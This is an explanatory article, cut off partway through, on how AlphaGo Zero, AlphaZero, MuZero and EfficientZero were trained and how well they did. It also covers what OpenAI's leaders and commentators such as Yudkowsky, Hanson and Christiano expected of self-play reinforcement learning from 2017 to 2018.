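# Expectations of general reinforcement-learning agents after AlphaZero, and how they fared from 2017 to 2022

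## What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by letting it act and strengthening whatever led to higher reward. In deep RL, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, chooses the actions or estimates how good they are. The approach became widely known when DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo began its training on records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

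Some leading researchers expected the method to produce general agents within years. A general agent is a single system that can handle many different tasks, including new ones, without being retrained for each. Much of the progress towards such agents up to 2022 came from language models instead. From 2024, reinforcement learning returned as a way to train those models further.

### The vocabulary, in one game of Go

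In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A player removes a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns.

A program that plays Black in Go is an agent, a system that observes an environment (the board) and chooses actions in it (the moves). Its policy is the rule that gives each possible move a probability in each position. One complete game is an episode. The agent is trained to increase its reward, a number that here is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This reward is sparse because it arrives only after the last move. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Training can take place in a simulator, a program that stands in for the environment and can run fast,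 in many copies, and restart at any time. Learning from scratch, also called pure RL, begins with random network weights and no human examples. In pretraining, by contrast, developers train a network to predict large amounts of existing data, usually text, before they train it for any task.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on his own, described the size of the problem in a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. A Go player has up to 361 points to choose from, and computers take roughly 250 to 300 moves to play a game to the end, so a full tree of continuations would have something like 361³⁰⁰ branches. The board gives no definite score for a single move during the game, so the program cannot simply calculate which move is best.

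### The first AlphaGo and its human games

DeepMind began by imitating people. Silver (2016) trained a policy network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play Go online. The network predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing. DeepMind then refined it by reinforcement learning and trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from a board position. During a match, a search program used the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. From the positions it examined, it also ran rollouts, which are fast, rough games played to the end. One version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger one, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

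Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave two reasons for not training it on human games. Expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and a system that copies experts may never surpass them. AlphaGo Zero therefore started from random weights. It received only the positions of the stones, without the hand-designed features of earlier versions. It used one network instead of AlphaGo's two, and it played no rollouts.

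### The training loop

The network takes the current position and the seven before it as input and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Both outputs are uninformative at first because the weights start out random.

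Before every move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move in the tree it stores the probability P that the network gave the move, the number N of times the search has tried it, and the average value Q of the positions that followed. A single simulation walks down the tree, and at each step it takes the move with the highest total of

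Q + k · P · √(visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

where k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rated highly and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N grows. When the walk reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the resulting v enters the averages of all the moves that led there. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

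After 1,600 simulations, the visit counts at the top of the tree become a new set of move probabilities, **π**. These are usually much better than the network's own probabilities, **p**, because the network computes **p** without looking ahead. For the first 30 moves, the program picks its move at random in proportion to the visit counts, and after that it plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues also mixed random noise into **p** at the top of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any legal move. This is called exploration, which means trying actions with unknown results in order to find better ones.

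When the game ends, the program scores it and records for every position the search probabilities **π** and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights θ to reduce one quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the forecast. If the network valued a position at +0.4 and the player lost, the squared error is (−1.4)², or 1.96.

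The middle term, the cross-entropy, sums over all moves a and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. Suppose there are only three moves, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while the search gave them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The term is then about 1.19, and it would fall to about 0.64 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, penalises large weights to keep the network from memorising its training games.

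After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating self-play games. Its better outputs made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better targets for the next round of training.

### A target for every move

AlphaGo Zero's loss function used the move probabilities from its search as well as the results of games. A game of 250 moves supplied one result and 250 sets of search probabilities, each correcting what the network would have played.

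On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang compared AlphaGo Zero's training method with a simpler one that reinforces all the winner's moves. If two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, one might win 51 because of a single better move in one game. Training on the winner's moves would reinforce that move along with thousands of uninformative ones, and the program has no direct way to tell which move made the difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. AlphaGo Zero largely avoids it because its search proposes an improvement at each position, in lost games as well as won ones. The search also gives the program more to learn from than a single recommended move, because it assigns a probability to every alternative. Because every game of Go has a winner, even two random players generate a usable reward from the start.

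The improvement is not guaranteed. Jang pointed out that a search relying on bad value estimates can choose worse moves than the network alone would. The results of finished games correct the value estimates. Early in training, the network mostly learns to judge positions near the end of the game, where the winner is nearly settled, and the search then uses those judgements to evaluate earlier positions.

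To use the method elsewhere, the search must be able to try a move, see what follows and take it back thousands of times before choosing one. Where that is impossible, there are no per-move targets and the learner has only the reward. Language models raise a different difficulty because the search formula depends on counting repeated visits to the same move, and a model that writes text will almost never produce the same step twice. Jang considered it an open question whether another form of search could work for language models.

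The search also accounts for much of the finished player's strength. Silver and colleagues gave the fully trained AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo Fan of 2015.

### Results in Go

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days, and its second, which used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days. The table compares them with the three AlphaZero runs from the December 2017 preprint.

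| Run | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
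| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaGo Zero's famous 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee exaggerates the benefit of learning without human data, because AlphaGo Lee also used an older type of network. When Silver and colleagues tested the parts separately, the newer design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added around 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11.

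To compare self-play with learning from human examples, the team also trained an identical network purely to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later dropped some for its own variations. It learned ladders, long running captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late.

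The "4 TPUs" often cited for AlphaGo Zero refer to the machine that played the matches (a TPU is Google's own chip for neural networks). Training the network took 64 graphics processors. The paper does not give the hardware that generated the self-play games, of which there were 4.9 million in three days, or about 19 per second. A blog analysis, Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, estimates about 2,000 TPUs running in parallel and adds that Aja Huang, one of the DeepMind team, confirmed the number. Jang credits KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, with a 40-fold cut in the computing needed to train a strong Go player from scratch.

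### Chess and shogi

Go suits the kind of network DeepMind used. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explained why chess and shogi looked less promising. A Go pattern means much the same wherever it lies on the board, and stones affect their neighbours. In chess, however, a pawn's moves depend on where it stands, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Chess and shogi also allow draws.

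AlphaZero differs from AlphaGo Zero in small ways, mostly in what it leaves out. It predicts the expected result, counting a draw as 0, and does not use the symmetries of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of each position to learn from. It updates a single network continuously and skips the 400-game test. Nearly all settings stayed the same across the three games. The team used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program whose evaluation function experts had refined for years, after four hours of training. It surpassed Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, in less than two.

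The first chess match left some room for doubt because it had only 100 games and gave Stockfish a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The final version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), removed most of that doubt. It reported 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours a side plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also clearly beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong book of prepared openings. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. For Go, AlphaZero trained for 13 days this time, with fewer training chips. In chess, it examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

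The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. People still had to write the rules into the program and design the encoding of boards and moves. The move encoding covered 4,672 possible moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi, though a plainer one gave almost the same results.

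### What the method takes from Go

Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that similar techniques might work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Go is highly structured, and each part of the training loop depends on some of that structure.

The rules of Go are known and complete, so the program can compute exactly which position follows from any move, and the search needs this to look ahead. The same rules make the simulator perfect, so the trained network loses no skill when it plays opponents outside it. Because both players see the whole board, the agent never has to infer hidden information. Moves are discrete and number at most 362, few enough for the network to give each one a probability and for the search to count its visits.

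Episodes are also short. Silver and colleagues stopped any training game at 722 moves, so at 0.4 seconds a move even the longest took under five minutes. Finally, the result is beyond dispute. Human players settle the score partly by agreeing on which stones are dead, which a program cannot do, so the team trained with a variant of the rules that computes the winner from the stones on the board.

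Silver and colleagues described the approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Chess and shogi, like Go, are games of this kind, so AlphaZero's victories in them did not show how well the method would work without these advantages.

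## What people expected in 2017 and 2018

DeepMind's public claims for AlphaGo Zero extended well beyond board games, but not to general agents. In Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, described AlphaGo as a big step towards "general purpose learning algorithms". He named drug discovery, proteins, quantum chemistry and materials design as possible uses, and speculated about finding a room-temperature superconductor. DeepMind expected the algorithm to need only minor modifications for many such problems. In the company's own announcement, Silver and Hassabis also named reducing energy consumption as a possible use, and cautioned that it was "still early days".

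Like Go, the uses that DeepMind listed involve searching an enormous number of possibilities for the best one. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) gave this as the main condition for the method to work well. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* pointed to fields that a computer can simulate well, such as protein folding and particle physics. Household robots were not on these lists. DeepMind gave no dates, and Synergia Foundation's *AlphaGo wins again* quotes Hassabis as saying "we're obviously a long way from full AI".

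Tim Salimans, a research scientist at DeepMind's rival OpenAI, took a similar view. He told the reporter that AlphaGo Zero was about as general as the state of the art allowed. He said it was not general enough to apply directly to the problems DeepMind had named, but it might be a first step towards solving them.

### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private

Some of Salimans's employers were much bolder in their emails. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with 55 staff, and its leaders reported regularly to Elon Musk, its co-chair and an important funder. The emails became public in 2024 because of Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, another founder. OpenAI (2024) published some of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines those with emails from the court documents.

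The emails often mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which a draft of OpenAI's charter from April 2018 defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work".

The emails are imperfect evidence of what people believed. Sutskever and Brockman, who wrote most of the predictions, wanted money and computers from Musk, which gave them a reason to sound confident. Two parties to a lawsuit selected the emails, and some passages are redacted. But the writers did not expect the public to read them, and several of the predictions are specific enough to check.

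On 12 June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, sent Musk the first of his fortnightly updates. One of its headings was "Self play as a key path to AGI". Sutskever called self-play among several agents "magical" because the agents challenge one another at exactly the right level, however capable they are. He thought the pressure to become more intelligent would never end, since each agent can get ahead only by outsmarting the others. He also liked that self-play gets "something out of nothing", because a competitive game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

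The update included two short-term promises. Within a month, OpenAI would "solve" the one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams, normally of five players each, try to destroy each other's base. Within six months, a robot hand would do at least one of three things: solve a Rubik's cube single-handed, spin a pen, or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls.

OpenAI planned to train the hand with Hindsight Experience Replay, a method for tasks with sparse rewards. Sutskever explained the idea in a talk transcribed by Hart (2018, *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*). Suppose a robot has to push a puck to a marked spot but misses every time and so never earns a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no success to strengthen. Hindsight Experience Replay treats the place where the puck ended up as if it had been the goal, so every miss becomes a successful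 example of reaching some spot. Because the policy receives the goal as one of its inputs, it can learn from these examples how to reach the marked spot too. OpenAI meant to train the hand in a simulator and then move the policy to the physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

### The three-year list

Sutskever's most ambitious email, "The business of building AGI", followed on 12 July 2017. He claimed that the simplest early ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough computers. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers cannot keep its details in their heads and improve on it quickly. Faster hardware therefore makes more breakthroughs possible, and Sutskever expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four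 to five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in total.

Sutskever admitted that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas". Researchers did not know how to make a system use what it understood about one thing to learn another, for instance to go from counting to multiplication to word problems. They also did not know how to make a system curious, how to train it to discover underlying causes as a scientist does, or how to make it adapt to situations its training had not covered. He gave no solutions, but argued from history that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had the hardware to run the relevant experiments.

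Within three years, he wrote, robotics should be "completely solved", and AI should prove a long-unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. Chatbots should be convincing by then, though none would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In as little as four years, a single overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation with many agents. On the fastest schedule, AGI would arrive between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Sutskever thought the hardware for it would cost less than $10 billion.

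His view of hardware had changed quickly. In February 2016 he had told Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role". By June 2017 he thought 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI attributes the change at least partly to Dota, which needed far more computing power than the team had first expected. Each experiment on the small one-against-one version of the game already used more than 1,000 processor cores.

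These emails predate AlphaGo Zero, so OpenAI's leaders had settled on self-play before they saw how well it could do without human games. The new result strengthened that plan.

### From a credible path to shorter timelines

OpenAI's Dota program beat top professionals one against one in August 2017, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for the organisation's next step. He had changed his mind by 31 January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)" and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. Brockman thought the past five years had produced only two major demonstrations of working systems, AlphaZero and the one-against-one Dota program.

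Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years. He believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety "in broad strokes" within three years. He acknowledged a "small but finite number of limitations" that kept deep learning from working with as little experience as a person needs.

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, sent Musk his own assessment the same day. He strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient, because the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. Self-play was not part of his argument. The two emails show general agreement that scale mattered, but less agreement on what to scale.

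On 23 April 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported hearing from Altman that work on the full five-against-five version of Dota was going better than expected. The program's sharp improvement, she said, was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. This report is third-hand and gives no indication of how many people were worried or how much their estimates had moved. Altman also thought OpenAI would soon beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must perform a long series of correct actions before scoring.

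On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that after a final Dota tournament OpenAI would "call model-free RL complete". Model-free reinforcement learning improves a policy directly from experience, without a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Part of the team would then return to one-against-one Dota with model-based reinforcement learning, which uses such a model. The robot-hand feats, which Sutskever had promised for December 2017, were now due in early 2019. Altman also reported fast progress on language and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year.

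The table lists the predictions that gave a date or timeframe. Where an email gives only a number of months or years, the last column shows the date that long after the email was sent.

| Date | Author | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever | Solve one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 |
| 12 June 2017 | Sutskever | Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | December 2017 |
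| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a neural network) | End of August 2017 |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Robotics completely solved | July 2020 |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Convincing chatbots that still fail the Turing test | July 2020 |
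| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Deep-learning hardware speeds up tenfold each year | Through 2021 or 2022 |
| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Enough computing power for AGI in an overnight run, then the right algorithm | From July 2021, then 2–4 years more |
| 20 July 2017 | Sutskever | Physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, as a simulated one already had | September 2017 |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman | Safety solved in broad strokes | January 2021 |
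| 23 April 2018 | Altman, through Zilis | *Montezuma's Revenge* beaten | "Shortly" |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman | Robot-hand demonstrations, including a Rubik's cube | First quarter of 2019 |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman | Short stories and a good dialogue bot (a hope) | 2019 |

### Sutskever's lectures

Sutskever also argued for self-play in public in 2018, without giving the dates. The abstract of one talk, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, lists what he saw as its attractions: a finely graded curriculum, a potentially endless incentive to improve, and a way of "converting compute into data". A self-play system can keep producing new training games for as long as it has computing power.

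Ilya Sutskever described where the approach might lead in a lecture to an AGI course at MIT. The blog post *Ilya Sutskever* dates the lecture to 1 February 2018, the day after Brockman's email. He suggested that human brains grew because our ancestors' survival came to depend more on their standing in the tribe than on lions and tigers, and a slightly larger brain helps in dealing with other large-brained creatures. A simulated society of agents might develop in the same way, producing language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system. The Dota program had gone from random play to world-champion level in about five months. If general intelligence could emerge in such a society, and if its agents improved as quickly, they would soon become very capable.

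Sutskever called this speculative and stated both conditions. In the discussion afterwards, he agreed that AI's command of language was far from great, but he expected existing language models to improve a good deal simply by becoming larger. So he had two routes in mind, and he spent the lecture on self-play.

### The argument in four premises

The emails and lectures contain the same argument, which has four premises and concludes that enough computing power, used for self-play in a rich enough simulation, will produce general agents. AlphaZero supported some of the premises much better than others.

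1. Self-play supplies an endless curriculum. An agent that plays against copies of itself wins about half the time at any level of skill, so its opponents are never far too weak or too strong to learn from. AlphaZero supports this for board games, where it rose from random moves to superhuman play without anyone choosing its opponents. Whether the improvement would have continued without limit is unknown. The DeepMind team told Nextgov's reporter that they had not found AlphaGo Zero's ceiling and had stopped because further training no longer seemed worthwhile.

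2. Simple rules can require complex skill. This is the premise that AlphaZero supports best. The rules of Go take a few minutes to learn, and self-play under those rules was enough to rediscover corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries. It does not follow that some other simple game would require language or common sense, which is why Sutskever's lecture turned to simulated societies.

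3. Compute for training is growing fast. AlphaZero showed what a large amount of compute could achieve, but it was no test of the forecast that hardware would become ten times faster every year, which depended on chip designers and on budgets.

4. Skill learned in simulation will transfer to other tasks. AlphaZero offers no support here, because each of its networks played only the game it had trained on.

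Sutskever had some evidence for transfer from OpenAI's experiments. In one, two simulated humanoids learned by self-play to push each other out of a ring. When the researchers removed one humanoid and applied large random forces to the other, it kept its balance fairly well because it had trained against an opponent pushing it. In another, a robot arm had to push a hockey puck to a red dot. The physical arm shook and failed when it ran a policy trained in an ordinary simulator. The team then randomly varied friction, gravity and other physical properties during training without giving the policy their values, so it had to infer them from how objects responded. The new policy worked much better on the physical arm.

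Both are modest cases, because each agent applied a skill to much the same task. The wrestler used its balance to stay upright, and the arm pushed a puck on a table after learning to do so in a simulator. Sutskever had hoped to take agents out of self-play and train them a little further on useful tasks that researchers could not otherwise solve. Hart records that he told his audience this "hasn't been done". He also said a related experiment worked only because the training and test tasks came from the same distribution, meaning the same range of tasks in the same proportions.

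The lack of evidence for transfer is a serious gap, because without transfer the other three premises support only a prediction of stronger players of particular games. Sutskever had listed something close to transfer as missing in July 2017, when he asked how a system could apply its understanding of one thing to another and adapt to unfamiliar situations. At that point the argument relied on his confidence that researchers with enough hardware would find the answer.

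### Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero also revived a debate about the speed of AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier over whether AI might "foom", meaning one system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely and considered architecture, the basic design of a mind, very important. Hanson thought ability depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which companies across the whole economy would have to build.

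In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the new program favoured his side of the debate. He argued that discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had made it stronger, and that a single laboratory had built it with a simple design, without buying components from an economy of specialists. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being so far ahead that its developers lost interest in further gains. Yudkowsky had expected such leaps mainly from systems that improve their own design, but this one had happened without that.

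His claim was about the speed of progress. He wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI" and accepted that people have some ability that makes them far more general. But he argued that if AI progress had to be slow and specific to each domain even for systems with that ability, a system without it should not have advanced so fast. He expected people to reply that Go is a closed system, while the wider world contains facts that are slow to learn. He asked anyone who relied on that reply to state it explicitly as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

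Hanson answered that the dispute was about how one system's abilities compared with the whole world's, over a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Averaged over those tasks, progress had been slow, and he estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Computer science had long had simple, general tools that did particular jobs better than any person, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. Most practical problems still needed complicated combinations of tools, and he saw no reason to think this tool was the last one needed, or close to the last.

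Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much can be inferred from one simple method's success about tasks unlike the one it solved. AlphaZero's success in chess and shogi two months later slightly strengthened Yudkowsky's case. It barely weakened Hanson's, because three board games are a tiny part of the economy. Hanson later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he could change his mind if he saw evidence of big, "lumpy" innovations that make a large difference to a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

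Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it could also describe the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They too combined a simple, standard architecture with a lot of computing power and beat more specialised systems. If he was right, Yudkowsky's point about simple designs did not depend on self-play and could hold even if self-play did not lead to AGI.

### A use for the training loop in AI safety

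Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was more interested in how AlphaGo Zero was trained than in how well it played. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compared its training with his own proposal for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He proposed to keep the loop in which a network learns from its own search, but to replace the search with a slower form of deliberation. A question-answering system might break a hard question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. A new version would learn to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle would repeat.

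This procedure appealed to Christiano because it does not start from a reward function, and he thought it unclear where to find one that faithfully captures what people care about. He hoped that a system which began with roughly the right aims would keep them while "thinking longer". He did not predict that AGI would resemble AlphaGo Zero, but he wrote that if powerful systems did turn out that way "by good fortune", the approach might solve much of the problem of aligning them.

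### Doubts about going beyond games

Other researchers thought the method would have limited use outside games. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the work technically very impressive in Scientific American's *AI versus AI*, but thought it a mistake to draw lessons from it about general intelligence. He expected the approach to fail in robotics and language understanding, where the possible situations are more complex and "there isn't a clear objective function". The rules of Go define winning, but no such rule exists for summarising a report or tidying a kitchen, so someone has to decide what counts as success before self-play can begin, a step that none of the four premises covers.

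Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University, said in AFP's *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter* (2017) that DeepMind had shown software can become expert in one domain after another, but that it did not become generally intelligent in the process. People had come up with the clever ideas that made AlphaGo Zero better, and Sandberg said he would start to worry when software came up with such ideas. Early in 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions, with dates, of far slower progress, and Alex Irpan, a Google researcher, published a technical critique of deep RL.

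Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to the description of AlphaGo Zero as a blank slate. Smithsonian Magazine reported his doubts in October 2017, and he discussed them at length in a January 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. The objection has some force, because DeepMind's engineers had supplied the rules, the tree search, the board's symmetries and a type of network suited to patterns on a grid.

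Part of this objection does not apply to AlphaZero, which succeeded without using the symmetries. But it still used the rules and search, which are the hardest parts to supply for a robot or an open environment, where nobody can write down exactly what each action will lead to.

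## Why learning from scratch was so costly

Most deep RL systems of 2018 were model-free, so they could not look ahead as AlphaZero does and improved only through the rewards their own actions happened to earn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, wrote that whenever people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he was right at least 70% of the time. He believed deep RL could work eventually, but he wanted newcomers to know what to expect.

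### Hours of play on Atari

The usual test was a set of 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. Researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN, the DeepMind program that revived interest in RL, estimates from the screen how many points each joystick action will eventually bring. Its median score over the 57 games never reached 100%, even after 200 million frames of each game. Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN in 2017, reached 100% after about 18 million frames. At 60 frames per second, that is 83 hours of play for a game that most people pick up within minutes. Simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps per task, even though the program received the exact position of every joint rather than images.

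Irpan attributed this inefficiency to the generality of the method. An algorithm that assumes nothing about its environment must learn by trial and error what a specialised one has built in. Ordinary tree search outscored DQN on Atari when it could use the game emulator to look ahead. A planner with access to the physics simulator controlled simulated robots almost in real time, with no training, on a computer from 2012. Irpan conceded that these comparisons were unfair, because DQN had no model to plan with. They still show how much a model helps, and so why researchers wanted agents that could learn one.

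DeepMind built such an agent, MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the rules with a neural network. The network turns the latest screens into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. It then predicts the reward and the next hidden state for a possible action, so the search can try out sequences of actions without playing them in the game. It also predicts a policy and a value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for board positions. Training compares these predictions, up to five steps ahead, with the rewards that followed and with the results of the search. The model can ignore anything that has no effect on the score, because the hidden state does not have to reproduce the screen.

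MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without knowing the rules. On Atari, its median score was 2,041% of human level, but it used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play. Another version learned more from the same experience by rerunning its search on old games with the newest network. After 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731%, compared with 231% for the earlier agent Rainbow.

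Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, cut the experience to 400,000 frames per game, about two hours of play. The human testers had also had about two hours to practise. With so little data, MuZero's median was only 23%. Ye and colleagues found that its model had too little to learn from, because rewards are single numbers and often rare. Their agent, EfficientZero, makes three changes:

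- The hidden state that the model predicts for the next moment has to match the one the network computes from the actual next screen. Each comparison involves at least a few hundred numbers, where a reward supplies one.
- The model predicts the total reward over the next few steps, and not the exact step on which each point arrives. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, it is easy to foresee that a motionless player will miss the ball and hard to say on which frame.
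- Old experience reflects the choices of an earlier, weaker policy, so the program runs new searches to update the value estimates based on it.

EfficientZero achieved a median of 109% and a mean of 194% on a standard selection of 26 games. Without the first change, the median fell to 34%. This is a strong answer to Irpan's complaint about the 83 hours, though not for every game. EfficientZero beat the human testers on 14 of the 26, and its score on *Breakout* alone contributes 55 of the 194 points in the mean. On *Private Eye* it scored 97, against 69,571 for the human. The saving in experience also requires more computing. *SpeedyZero*, a later paper on accelerating EfficientZero, notes that methods of this kind often take much longer to train than model-free ones.

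### One success in 10²⁰ tries

*Private Eye* is hard because a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points.

A small example shows how quickly such a delay makes random play hopeless. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices with 10 options each, only one option is right each time, and the agent receives a reward only if all 20 choices are right. Random play succeeds with probability

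(1/10)²⁰ = 1/10²⁰

so it needs 10²⁰ tries on average. A simulator running a million tries per second would take about three million years. Now suppose the agent learns after each choice whether it was right. It needs at most 10 guesses per choice, or 200 in total. The task is the same, and only the timing of the feedback has changed.

Information theory gives another view of the same problem. Picking out one sequence from 10²⁰ takes about 66 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an agent wins with probability p, the result of an episode carries on average

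H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than one bit, and it equals one only when p is 1/2. At a success rate of 1 in 100 it is 0.08 bits. For the 20 choices it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits, because the agent could have predicted the failure in advance.

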